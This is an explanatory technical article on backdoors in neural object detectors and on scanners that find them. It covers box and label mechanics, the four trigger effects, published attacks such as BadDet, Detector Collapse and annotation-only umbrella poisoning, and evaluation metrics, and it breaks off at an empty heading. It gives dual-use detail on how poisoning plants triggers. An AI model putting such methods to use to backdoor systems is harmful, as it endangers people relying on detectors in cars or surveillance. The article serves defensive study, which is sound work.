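# Scanning object detectors for backdoors that change labels, boxes or both

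## How object detectors produce boxes and labels, and what a backdoor is

An object detector ("detector" from here on) is a neural network that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name and a confidence score. Engineers build detectors into self-driving cars, surveillance systems and software for reading medical scans.

Many users download a detector from a public model hub or pay someone else to train one, and they cannot see what went into the training. An attacker who can influence that training can leave a backdoor in the model. A backdoor, which some papers call a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is in the image. A scanner is a program that checks whether a trained model contains a backdoor.

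Much of the early work on scanners concerned image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector also outputs the positions of objects, so a trigger can make it mislabel an object, miss it, report one that isn't there or misplace its box. Readers need to know roughly how a detector produces boxes to judge a scanner's result.

### What a detector returns

Each entry in an object detector's output consists of a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Four numbers define the box, either as the coordinates of two opposite corners or as a centre point with a width and a height.

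The list is usually short because the detector discards most of the boxes it scores. *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, describes a scanner of that name and gives an example from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. One common detector scores 8,732 candidate boxes for every image and reports only 8 of them on average, called predicted boxes. A trigger changes the scores and positions of candidate boxes, but the user sees only the predicted boxes.

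### Measuring overlap

Several steps below need a measure of how closely two boxes match. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

It helps to know what a given IoU looks like. Take a box of width w and height h, and slide a copy of it sideways by a fraction d of its width, with d between 0 and 1. The two boxes still share a strip of width (1 − d)w, so the shared area is (1 − d)wh. Together they cover the sum of their areas minus the shared part, which would otherwise count twice: 2wh − (1 − d)wh = (1 + d)wh. Width and height cancel, and

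```
IoU = (1 − d) / (1 + d)
```

| Sideways shift, as a share of the width | IoU with the original box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| one third | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 |

Shifting a box sideways by half its width leaves half of the object inside it but lowers IoU to 0.33. A diagonal shift lowers IoU faster, to 0.5 when the box moves by only about 18% of both its width and its height.

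Once a predicted box is shifted by more than one full width, it no longer overlaps the object's box, and IoU is 0 regardless of the distance between them. A box right beside its object gets the same score as one in the opposite corner of the image. *Intersection over Union with smoothing for bounding box regression* (2023) aims to fix this weakness for training.

### One image through SSD

SSD, short for Single Shot MultiBox Detector, detects objects in one pass through the network. The basic version described in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) takes an image of 300×300 pixels as input. Its first layers come from VGG-16, an image classification network, with the final classification layers removed. Further layers produce smaller and smaller feature maps, which are grids whose cells each hold a numerical summary of one region of the image.

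SSD makes predictions from six of these grids, measuring 38, 19, 10, 5, 3 and 1 cells on a side. Each cell has default boxes with fixed positions and shapes (square, wide or tall). There are 4 per cell in the 38-cell, 3-cell and 1-cell grids and 6 per cell in the others, which gives 5,776 + 2,166 + 600 + 150 + 36 + 4 = 8,732 candidate boxes. About two thirds of them are on the finest grid, where the default boxes are about 30 pixels across and are used to detect small objects.

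For each default box, the network outputs one score per class and four offsets that move and stretch the box to fit the object better. One class is background, the label for a box that contains no object. PASCAL VOC, another standard dataset, has 20 object classes, so the network outputs 21 scores and 4 offsets per box, or roughly 218,000 numbers per image.

Two filters then reduce the number of candidate boxes. A confidence filter drops every box whose score is below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates by keeping only the higher-scoring box when two boxes of the same class overlap by more than a set IoU.

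Cheng and colleagues illustrate both filters with a photograph of a bear and four candidate boxes. A "kite" box with confidence 0.01 and a "bear" box with confidence 0.02 fail the confidence filter. That leaves two large "bear" boxes, with confidences of 0.73 and 0.92. Their IoU, calculated from the coordinates in the paper, is about 0.73. This is well above the usual limit, so NMS drops the less confident box and the user sees only one box for the bear.

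Non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares boxes only within a class. If a trigger changes the label on one of two boxes around the same bear to "dog", NMS no longer compares them and both can appear in the output. A partly successful attack may therefore show up as two labels on one animal.

The thresholds are set separately from the network's weights, and they vary. Liu and colleagues drop boxes below a confidence of 0.01, apply NMS at an IoU of 0.45 and keep the best 200 boxes per image. Cheng and colleagues give a confidence of 0.05 and an IoU of 0.5 as the usual defaults. The same model will produce different boxes under different settings, so it helps to check that two scans of one detector used the same settings before comparing them.

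### The same image through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN detects objects in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object, and another part classifies what is in them.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) rescales the image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. For a 1000×600 image, the feature map then has about 60×40 positions. Each position has 9 reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000. A small region proposal network gives each anchor four offsets and a score for whether it contains an object, whatever its class. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 reduces the proposals to about 2,000, and the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage.

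The second stage is the detection head that Girshick introduced in *Fast R-CNN* (2015). For each proposal, it takes the matching part of the feature map, pools it into a small fixed-size grid (e.g. 7×7) and passes the result through further layers. These layers output a set of probabilities over K object classes plus background, and four offsets for each of the K classes, so every class has its own refined box. A last round of NMS, run separately for each class, gives the predicted boxes.

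This design affects backdoors in two ways. First, the detector can lose an object at either stage, because the proposal network may rank its region too low or the head may label it background. Second, the box depends on the label. If a trigger makes the head label a car as a bus, the detector uses the bus offsets to produce the box, which may differ slightly from the car's box even if the attacker didn't intend to move it. SSD has one set of offsets per candidate box, shared by all classes, so changing a candidate's label does not switch it to another set of offsets.

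SSD and Faster R-CNN both date from 2015, which is old for this field, but people still use and study them. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes Faster R-CNN as a leading choice when accuracy matters most. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new scanner on Faster R-CNN and on YOLOv5, a one-stage detector like SSD.

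DETR, a later design introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), outputs a fixed number of predictions in one pass. Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction and teaches the model to label the remaining predictions "no object", which serves as the background class. DETR needs neither anchors nor NMS.

### Offsets and the training loss

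SSD and Faster R-CNN describe a box in the same way, by its difference from a reference box. Write x and y for the centre of the box, w and h for its width and height, and add the subscript a for the anchor or default box. The four offsets are

```
t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a        t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a
t_w = log(w / w_a)           t_h = log(h / h_a)
```

The detector inverts these formulas to turn the network's output into a box: x = x_a + w_a · t_x, and w = w_a · exp(t_w). The original formulas divide by the anchor's width, which makes the offsets independent of the object's size. For an anchor 120 pixels wide, a t_x of one third moves the centre 40 pixels to the right. If the size stays the same, the shift formula above gives an IoU of 0.5 between the old and new positions. Faster R-CNN applies the formulas twice, once from anchor to proposal and once from proposal to final box.

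Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors on annotated images. For one candidate box the loss has a classification term and a regression term:

```
L = L_cls + λ · [box contains an object] · L_reg
```

L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. L_reg compares the four predicted offsets with the four correct ones and adds up the errors. Girshick measures each error e with smooth L1, which equals 0.5e² when |e| is below 1 and |e| − 0.5 otherwise, so that a few very inaccurate boxes do not dominate training. Liu et al. and Ren et al. use the same function. The weight λ, which balances the two terms, is 1 in SSD and in Girshick's detection head. It is 10 in the proposal network, where it offsets a difference in how the two terms are averaged over boxes.

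The bracket equals 1 for a box that contains an object and 0 for background, and the box's IoU with the annotated boxes determines which. SSD treats a default box as containing an object if its IoU with some annotated box is above 0.5, or if it is the best match for an object. The proposal network requires an IoU above 0.7 or, again, the best match. It treats anchors with an IoU below 0.3 as background and ignores those in between.

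A background box has no correct position, so its loss has no regression term and the network learns only to classify it as background. Nearly all candidate boxes are background, so SSD limits the imbalance during training by keeping at most three background boxes for every box with an object, choosing the ones it gets most wrong.

The background class also explains how an object can disappear from the output. The network still produces candidate boxes for the object, but their scores for every object class are too low to pass the filters.

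### Measuring accuracy: mAP

The standard accuracy measure for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), needs a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The usual rule comes from the PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly competition that ended in 2012. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, counts a box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 50% with an annotated box. Extra boxes on the same object count as errors, so five boxes on one dog make one correct detection and four false ones.

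For each class, the evaluation then ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each step. Average precision summarises the resulting precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

The COCO dataset uses a stricter version of mAP, which averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, a box shifted sideways by just 3% of its width no longer counts as correct. Ren and colleagues report that the same Faster R-CNN model scores 42.7% on COCO at the single threshold of 0.5 and 21.9% averaged over the ten. An mAP figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. A backdoor that shifts accurate boxes sideways by a quarter of their width would not lower a detector's mAP at the 0.5 threshold,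 because the IoU would still be 0.6.

### Backdoors

*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a classifier for American street signs. The classifier recognised signs normally but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. The paper focused on outsourced training, where the customer checks the finished model on ordinary images and finds nothing wrong.

In object detectors, a backdoor's trigger is usually a small patch, such as a sticker, either on the object under attack or elsewhere in the scene. It can also be a combination of ordinary objects. Cheng and colleagues mention a backdoor that makes the model label a person as a car when the person is next to a traffic light.

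Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data so that the network learns to link the trigger with a wrong output. Some attackers control only the data, while others control the whole training process. Cheng et al. and Wang et al. both assume this stronger kind of attacker when they evaluate their scanners.

The victim class is the class whose objects the trigger affects, and the target class is the class the attacker wants the detector to report. In one example in *ODSCAN*, a patch on an aerial photograph changes a roundabout's label to "airport" without moving its box, so roundabout is the victim class and airport is the target class. Background can be either. It is the target class when the trigger makes the detector miss an object, and the victim class when the trigger makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

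The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test cases in which the attack has its intended effect. That effect varies by attack, so an ASR for erasing objects and an ASR for relabelling them measure different things.

A good backdoor has a high ASR and barely changes mAP on clean images. Cheng and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored models for each of three kinds of detector. The backdoor's trigger relabels every object in the image. The averages were as follows.

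| Detector | mAP, clean models | mAP on clean images, backdoored models | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.849 | 0.847 | 87.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.967 | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 84.2% |

The largest drop in mean average precision (mAP) among these backdoored models is 0.008. Scanning is useful because a buyer who tests a detector only on ordinary images would have no reason to reject any of them. The buyer also can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger.

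### What a scanner does and what it has to work with

Scanning is one of several defences against backdoors, and papers do not always distinguish between them. A scanner checks the model for a backdoor, normally before anyone deploys it. An input filter checks each image while the detector is in use, so it cannot catch anything until an attacker shows the trigger. Repair changes the model's weights to try to remove the backdoor, and the changed model needs testing again. Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *BadNets*, the street-sign backdoor persisted after retraining for another task, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

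A scanner usually has the model's weights and about 10 to 20 clean images per class. Cheng and colleagues assume 20 and note that the images can come from public sources. The scanner has no triggered images and no information about what the trigger looks like, which classes it affects or whether there is one at all.

The scanner by Wang and colleagues works without the detector's weights, but it needs the candidate boxes from before NMS and the number of objects of each class in the training data. A buyer who has only an online service that returns predicted boxes could use neither this scanner nor one that needs the weights.

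The main constraint on scanning methods is the lack of triggered images. A scanner can try to construct a working trigger by optimisation, called trigger inversion, or it can look for traces of poisoning in the weights or in the model's behaviour on clean images.

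## What a trigger can do to a detector's predictions

Scanning a detector without triggered images still requires specifying what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Attackers try to cause four basic effects, alone or in combination.

### The four effects

- Misclassification: the box stays in place and its label changes, as with the roundabout in an aerial photograph that a detector reports as an airport.
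- Disappearance: the detector misses the object. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, show a photograph of several zebras, one of them with a patch on it. The detector finds every zebra except that one.
- Appearance: the detector reports an object that isn't there. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, put a small patch on an empty stretch of highway, and the detector reports a person.
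- Relocation: the label is right and the box is in the wrong place. In another aerial photograph, from Cheng and colleagues, the "roundabout" box sits to the right of the roundabout and there is no box on the roundabout itself.

The names for these effects vary between papers. Reese and colleagues wrote the last report from TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. TrojAI's organisers call disappearance "evasion", appearance "injection" and relocation "localization". Chan and colleagues call appearance "generation".

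### Local and global triggers

Triggers also differ in how many objects they affect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts the TrojAI test sets, and its *object-detection-feb2023* describes the one from the programme's thirteenth round. In that set, a local trigger affects only the object it sits on, while a global trigger affects every box of the victim class. For example, if the trigger makes objects disappear, a local patch on one zebra hides only that zebra, but a global patch hides every zebra in the image. Reese and colleagues add that a global trigger can sit in the background, away from any object it affects.

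Someone testing a suspected trigger will see no effect from a local one unless they put it on an object of the right class. A global trigger works when placed in the background, but a tester who checks only the objects next to it will miss most of its effect.

"Global" means something else in *BadDet*, where one patch turns objects of every class in the image into the target class. A claim that a scanner handles global triggers could have either meaning.

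### One definition for all four

Cheng and colleagues express the four effects in a single form. They argue that a defender would otherwise need a separate scanner for each attack and would have to run them one after another.

Let x be a clean image and x ⊕ t the same image with trigger t on it. M is the network and P stands for the two filters after it, so P(M(x ⊕ t)) is the list of predicted boxes for the triggered image. The victim object has box b_v and class y_v, the trigger has box b_t, and the target class is y_t. The definition has two conditions:

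```
leaving:    (b_v, y_v)  is not in  P(M(x ⊕ t))
arrival:    (F(b_v, b_t), y_t)  is in  P(M(x ⊕ t))
```

The function F takes the victim's box and the trigger's box and returns the new box's location. Each effect corresponds to a choice of F and target class. The last column of the table below follows from the PASCAL VOC rule for correct boxes, if the detector had found the object before the trigger appeared.

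| Effect | Arriving box, F | Arriving label | Errors in a standard evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | b_v | a different class | one missed object of the victim class, one false box of the target class |
| Disappearance | none | none | one missed object |
| Appearance | b_t, or a box near it | the target class | one false box |
| Relocation | b_v + c, for a fixed shift c | y_v, unchanged | one missed object and one false box, both of the victim class |

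Disappearance uses only the leaving condition, because its target class is background and no new box arrives.

The definition covers appearance only if it is read more loosely. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the real roundabout stays in the output and a second "roundabout" box appears on the trigger, so no object is removed from the output. The definition fits if the victim is the piece of background under the new box, because background boxes are never in the output anyway.

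F also does not have to return a box that matches the trigger's. Chan and colleagues use a 9×9-pixel trigger that produces a "person" box of 30×60 pixels centred on it. The IoU between the trigger and that box is 81/1800, or less than 0.05, so a search for a new box the size of the trigger would miss it.

A relocation combines the leaving condition, which alone describes a disappearance, with the arrival condition, which alone describes an appearance, and uses the same label in both. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is also what happens inside the network. The candidate box on the object becomes background, and a different candidate box that was background takes the object's label, so no box has to move. Their scanner relies on this to treat a change in position as two changes in label.

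In TrojAI's version of relocation, as NIST describes it, the box moves in a chosen cardinal direction by its own size, so a box 120 pixels wide and 80 high would move 120 pixels to the right, for example, or 80 pixels down. The new box only touches the old one along an edge, so IoU is 0 and the leaving condition holds. With a smaller c it might not. Shifting a box by a tenth of its width leaves an IoU of 0.82, and an evaluation with the usual threshold of 0.5 would treat the original box as still there.

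Cheng and colleagues say that their definition summarises existing attacks and may not represent future ones. For simplicity, it describes one victim object per image. It also assumes that the attack pairs a victim class with a target class. Wang and colleagues write that ODSCAN, the scanner built on this definition, fails when an attack has no such pairing.

### Conditions on colour, shape, texture and position

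The models in TrojAI's thirteenth round are SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR detectors, trained on aerial photographs or on synthetic scenes of invented traffic signs in front of street backgrounds. Many of TrojAI's triggers work only if they have particular properties, and NIST lists four that a trigger may need.

- Colour: a patch of the right shape in the wrong colour has no effect.
- Shape: a red square may work where a red triangle does not.
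- Texture: the surface pattern of the patch has to match.
- Position: the patch has to be in a certain part of the object.

A trigger's colour or position can also determine which wrong class the model predicts. Reese and colleagues give an example of a classifier that assigns one wrong label when a red polygon is placed on an object and a different wrong label when a blue polygon is placed on an object of the same class. NIST describes polygons of the same shape and colour whose target class depends on their position on the object. A single model in the programme could contain up to four triggers.

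The trigger's effect usually depends on the victim class as well. When Reese and colleagues built a class-specific backdoor, they also trained the model to ignore the patch on objects of other classes. This was to ensure that the model learned a link between two classes rather than treating the patch as an object in its own right.

Normal predictions on a nearly correct trigger are therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. A tester can put the right polygon on the right kind of sign but in the wrong corner, and get normal predictions. NIST's test set also contains spurious triggers, which are patches in an invalid form or patches shown to a clean model. These don't change the predictions, so an odd patch in someone's sample images doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

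Some TrojAI triggers have no location. Reese and colleagues describe "instagram" triggers, filters that change the colours of the whole picture, for instance to a sepia tone. They point out that such triggers undermine scanners that search for a compact patch. In the definition above, b_t would be the entire image for these triggers.

### How BadDet counts a success

*BadDet* was an early attempt to measure these effects systematically. Chan and colleagues define four attacks. Two of them are misclassifications with different reach, and none is a relocation. "Person" is the attacker's chosen class throughout: the class that appears, the class that other objects turn into, or the class that vanishes. (Chan and colleagues call it the target class in all four cases, although in a disappearance attack it is the victim.)

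The formula for the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the type of attack. For appearance attacks, it is the number of "person" boxes on triggers divided by the number of triggers. For the two misclassification attacks, it is the number of boxes that change to "person" divided by the number of objects of all other classes. For disappearance attacks, it is the number of "person" boxes that vanish divided by the number of people. A box counts only if its confidence and IoU are both above 0.5.

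| Attack | Effect | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation (OGA) | appearance | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification (RMA) | relabels the object under the trigger | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification (GMA) | relabels all objects in the image | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
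| Object disappearance (ODA) | disappearance | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

Making a false object appear is the easiest effect to obtain. Chan and colleagues argue that this is because the network only has to memorise the trigger, whereas to make a real object disappear, the trigger has to cancel that object's features. They attribute the lower misclassification rates on COCO to its many small objects.

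A patch on top of a person might hide the person from any detector, with or without a backdoor. As a control, they also tested the same patches on clean models, and fewer than 5% of the objects vanished, so occlusion explains little of the disappearance rate. The same check on any suspected trigger would show how much of its effect comes from occlusion.

What counts as "vanished" depends on the confidence threshold. *BadDet* counts a person as vanished when the confidence drops below 0.5. The average confidence of the vanished boxes is below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger. Under the default threshold of 0.05 that Cheng and colleagues give, some of these people would probably still appear in the output with low scores. Whether that counts as a disappearance depends on how the rest of the system handles weak detections.

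Placing the trigger at random positions made little difference. Regional misclassification still succeeded in 88.3% of cases and disappearance in 67.8%. But disappearance succeeded in only 37.2% of cases when the vanishing class was "sheep" instead of "person". Chan and colleagues put this down to the small number of sheep in the training data.

### Successes that were partly failures

BadDet counts a misclassification attack as successful if a box of the target class appears on the object, without checking whether the original box is gone. For example, a "person" box on a car counts as a success even if the "car" box is still there.

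Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) show in *BadDet+* that this happens often. They add a second measure, the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their original class. A complete misclassification needs a high ASR and a low TDR. They retrained the BadDet attack on three detectors and compared it with their own version, BadDet+, which assumes the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. The table shows results on COCO. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a descendant of DETR.

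| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 97.27% | 1.54% |

Together, the two rates imply that at least 99.48 + 44.74 − 100 = 44.2% of the triggered objects on Faster R-CNN carry both labels. Although the attack's ASR is above 99%, it replaced the label on only about 55% of them. On FCOS, it replaced the label on roughly a quarter.

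In Faster R-CNN, double labels can survive because NMS runs separately for each class. That can't be the whole explanation, because DINO also produces them and, like DETR, has no NMS.

The result is more extreme on photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers. On Faster R-CNN, BadDet reached an ASR of 94.1% with a TDR of 99.0%, so the detector still reported the true class of nearly every sign. Whether such an attack is dangerous depends on how the downstream system resolves two labels on one sign. BadDet+ had an ASR of 89.8% and a TDR of 26.8% on the same photographs. On YOLOv5, however, the older BadDet had both the higher ASR and the lower TDR.

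TDR is one part of a stricter evaluation protocol. Dunnett and colleagues also

- put the trigger on one object at a time and score each object separately, for disappearance as well as misclassification;
- scale the trigger with the object, as would happen if someone stuck it on a real sign and the camera moved closer;
- test several trigger positions within the object, including random ones on the traffic-sign data.

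Scaling the trigger patch with the object was enough to change some results a lot. An earlier disappearance attack, which Cheng, Hu and Cheng published in 2023, had an attack success rate of 61.8% on Faster R-CNN with a fixed-size patch and 38.2% with a scaled one. BadDet+ reached 98.5% in the scaled test.

Dunnett and colleagues count a disappearance as successful whenever the detector no longer reports the original class on the object. A car that the detector now labels "bus", or a car whose box has moved one width to the left, would also pass this test. To establish that an object has vanished from the predictions, an evaluator also has to check that no other box has appeared.

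ASRs from different papers are not comparable without these details. BadDet's regional misclassification has an ASR of 62.8% on Faster R-CNN and COCO in the original paper and 99.48% in Dunnett and colleagues' version. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of test objects. Dunnett and colleagues' rules exclude objects whose shorter side is under about 40 pixels, and Chan and colleagues say the attack fails on small objects.

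### Attacks on the whole scene

The attacks described so far add, remove or alter particular objects. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that disable the whole detector while the trigger is in view. The trigger covers 1/64 of the image and can be anywhere in it. Of the two variants, Sponge floods the output with false boxes, and Blinding makes the detector treat everything as background.

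On COCO, the trigger patch lowers the mAP of a Faster R-CNN model with the Sponge backdoor from 35.8% to 0.4%, and that of one with the Blinding backdoor from 36.0% to 6.6%. The patch has a much smaller effect on a model with no backdoor, lowering its mAP from 37.4% to 33.2%. YOLOv5's mAP falls from 34.5% to 2.1% under Sponge and from 34.1% to 8.5% under Blinding.

Sponge also slows the detector down, because many more candidates pass the confidence filter and must be processed by NMS. On a fast graphics card (an RTX 4090), YOLOv5 normally takes 5.1 milliseconds per COCO image, but with the trigger present it takes 114.3, a drop from about 196 frames per second to 9. On an ordinary processor the slowdown is about sevenfold. In a car, late predictions could be as harmful as wrong ones, and no measure based only on boxes and labels would capture the delay.

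Cheng and colleagues' definition does not fit these attacks well. Blinding makes every object disappear at once, which the leaving condition can describe object by object. Sponge has no victim object, and no function F specifies where its false boxes appear. A scanner that searches for one victim class and one target class has no natural pair to try.

### Why mAP does not identify the effect

Some papers report an attack's strength as the drop in mAP on triggered images. A large drop shows that the trigger harms the detector, but not how. A trigger that causes only a small drop may still be harmful.

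*BadDet* gives an example of the second problem. With YOLOv3 on COCO, the regional misclassification and disappearance attacks have nearly the same ASR, 59.4% and 57.4%. When Chan and colleagues score the triggered images against the true labels, mAP is 9.8% for misclassification and 53.5% for disappearance. The disappearance model has an mAP of 53.9% on clean images, so judged by mAP alone, the attack seems to have done almost nothing.

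Mean average precision (mAP) is averaged over classes, so it may change little when a detector fails on one class. The misclassification trigger affects objects of every class but one, while the disappearance trigger affects only people. COCO has 80 classes, so a fall in average precision for one class lowers mAP by 1/80 as much. On Faster R-CNN, where the disappearance trigger erases 80% of people, average precision for "person" falls from 56.8% to 11.2%. That loss of 45.6 points should lower mAP by about 0.6 points. Chan and colleagues report a fall of 0.8 points, from 36.9% to 36.1%, which looks like noise even though a pedestrian detector in this state would be useless.

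Low mAP can also make a disappearance attack look more successful than it is. Luo and colleagues published such an attack in 2023 and judged it by low mAP on triggered images. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack and counted the objects that had disappeared. On Faster R-CNN, only 44% of the objects had lost their original label, although the mAP of 3.75% suggested that nearly all had disappeared. On FCOS, 29% had lost their label, with an mAP of 4.89%. Many objects were still detected, but duplicate boxes on the same object and phantom boxes nearby had lowered the mAP. On DINO, the attack worked as intended, with an mAP of 0.19% and 98% of objects gone.

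Both variants of *Detector Collapse* reduce a detector's mAP on COCO to single digits, although one makes it predict far too many boxes and the other hardly any.

Average precision for each class reveals when only people disappear from the predictions, but it can't separate all the effects. A relocated box adds one missed object and one false box of the same class, and so does a trigger that erases a car and produces a false "car" at the other end of the street. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs results for each object that show whether the original label is still on the original box, and which new boxes have appeared and where.

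### Triggers in front of a camera

Most of these tests paste the trigger into a digital image. A physical trigger also has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested triggers on YOLOv5 by filming them from five angles and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres, with 100 frames for each. Fixed patterns set off the backdoor in 27% to 52% of frames averaged over the angles, depending on the pattern, and in 27% to 38% averaged over the distances. None of them worked at the farthest distance. A real basketball, with a backdoor trained on varied pictures of basketballs, worked in 76% of frames across the angles and 75% across the distances, but in only 40.5% at the farthest distance.

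On Dunnett and colleagues' traffic signs, the ASR is also lower for physical triggers than for digital ones. The disappearance version of BadDet+ has an ASR between 93% and 98%, depending on the detector, on ordinary test images with digital triggers at fixed positions. On photographs of physical triggers, the ASR is 60% for FCOS, 62% for Faster R-CNN, 66% for YOLOv5 and 85% for DINO.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) backdoored the detector DETR using a coffee mug as the trigger. They wanted the backdoor to work wherever the mug appeared, so they slid the trigger across each image and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over the positions. Averaged over six attack goals, a conventional patch trained in one corner had an ASR of 94% in that corner and 21% over all positions. The mug's rates were 94% and 91%.

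Liu and colleagues pasted photographs of a mug into dataset images, so the mug results show tolerance to position and size more than performance in front of a camera. They count a targeted misclassification as successful if at least one box on a real object in the image has the target label, so relabelling one object out of ten is enough. For untargeted appearance, they count any box that matches no real object. Clean detectors also produce such boxes, and Liu and colleagues give no rate for a clean model, so their 99.7% for this goal is hard to interpret. Their criterion for disappearance is stricter, because every object the attack is meant to erase must go undetected.

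A physical trigger can also be a relation between ordinary objects. In *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The detector then reports the person as a stop sign or misses the person, and some versions attack the umbrella at the same time. Zhao and colleagues tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine videos totalling 17,100 frames. With a steady person-and-umbrella pair in view, the ASR was above 98% at distances from 1 to 17 metres and in light ranging from indoor to strong sun. It stayed above 95% when people and umbrellas moved or changed. These are the best physical results here, though they come from a single relation and a small set of videos. *Phantom*, a 2026 conference paper, also uses interactions between objects as the trigger, and its effects include mislocated boxes, which it causes by interfering with NMS.

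### Poisoning that leaves the labels or the images alone

A buyer who can inspect the training data might look for poisoning there. Poisoning is most visible when the attacker changes both the images and their annotations, for example by adding a patch to a car and labeling the car "person", but an attacker doesn't have to change both.

The attack by Cheng, Hu and Cheng alters only the images and leaves every annotation correct. It is also one of the weaker attacks under Dunnett and colleagues' protocol, with an ASR between 32% and 38% on COCO when the trigger scales with the object. *Detector Collapse* also leaves the labels unchanged and is far more effective, but it requires the attacker to control the training process. Part of that attack is in the training code, so a clean-looking dataset is little evidence that the detector has no backdoor.

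*CIS-BA* does the reverse, leaving the images untouched and altering only some of the annotations. The images need no editing because the dataset already contains people with umbrellas. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a customer who outsources only the annotation work. Searching the images for strange patches would not help that customer. Comparing the annotations with the images might, although only 1.5% of the training images have altered annotations.

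Dunnett and colleagues conclude that a reliable disappearance attack requires the attacker to interfere with training as well as poison the data. The umbrella results suggest that poisoned data can be enough. Both findings may be right for the triggers tested, since Dunnett and colleagues used a small square on the object, while the umbrella is a large, familiar object above it. It seems safer for a buyer to assume that control over the annotations can be enough.

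## How to combine label change and box displacement in one Trojan score

Suppose a tester has a patch that might be a trigger, such as one a scanner reconstructed or an odd sticker from sample images. The tester pastes it into clean images and lists what changes in the detector's output, such as a different label, a missing box or a box that has moved. To compare two patches or two detectors, the tester has to turn these lists into numbers. A Trojan score is a number that summarises how strongly a model or a suspected trigger points to a backdoor.

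Label changes and box displacements have no natural common unit, so any score that combines them requires choosing how much displacement is as suspicious as a changed label.

### What published scores measure

Most published scores leave out box positions, so they don't have to combine label change with displacement. According to Reese and colleagues, a team from SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, put candidate triggers into images and counted how often the detector labeled objects of each class as each other class. A small neural network then estimated from these counts whether the detector had a backdoor. This method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on TrojAI's thirteenth round (0.5 is chance). If background is one of the classes, the counts would not distinguish a relocated box from an erased one, because both would appear as an object that turned into background.

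ODSCAN's final test also concerns only classes. Cheng and colleagues accept a reconstructed trigger as evidence of a backdoor if it works in at least 60% of cases and the detector reports the target class with a confidence of at least 0.8. The scanner by Wang and colleagues also leaves out box positions. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) presents TRACE, which checks images while a detector is in use. TRACE changes the foreground and background of each image and measures how much the objects' confidences vary.

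Research on adversarial perturbations, which are image changes that fool a detector with no backdoor, does take box positions into account. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022) measures the damage with a single number. For each box predicted in the original image, it takes the highest intersection over union (IoU) with any box of the same class in the altered image. It then averages these values over the original boxes, so an unchanged output scores 1 and lower scores mean more damage.

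If the image contains one object, the score is 0 whether the attack relabels the object, erases it or moves its box by a full width, so the score doesn't distinguish these effects. It also misses appearance attacks. A false pedestrian on an empty stretch of road leaves the score at 1, because the average covers only the original boxes. Doan and colleagues list such ghost objects among the errors they want to cause, but their formula doesn't count them.

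*Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) has separate terms for class and position, but they are part of an attack's objective and were not meant to show whether a model has a backdoor.

There doesn't seem to be a published Trojan score with an explicit displacement term. The score below illustrates how someone might build one, mainly to show which choices matter. Nobody has tested it on real backdoored detectors.

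### Building the score

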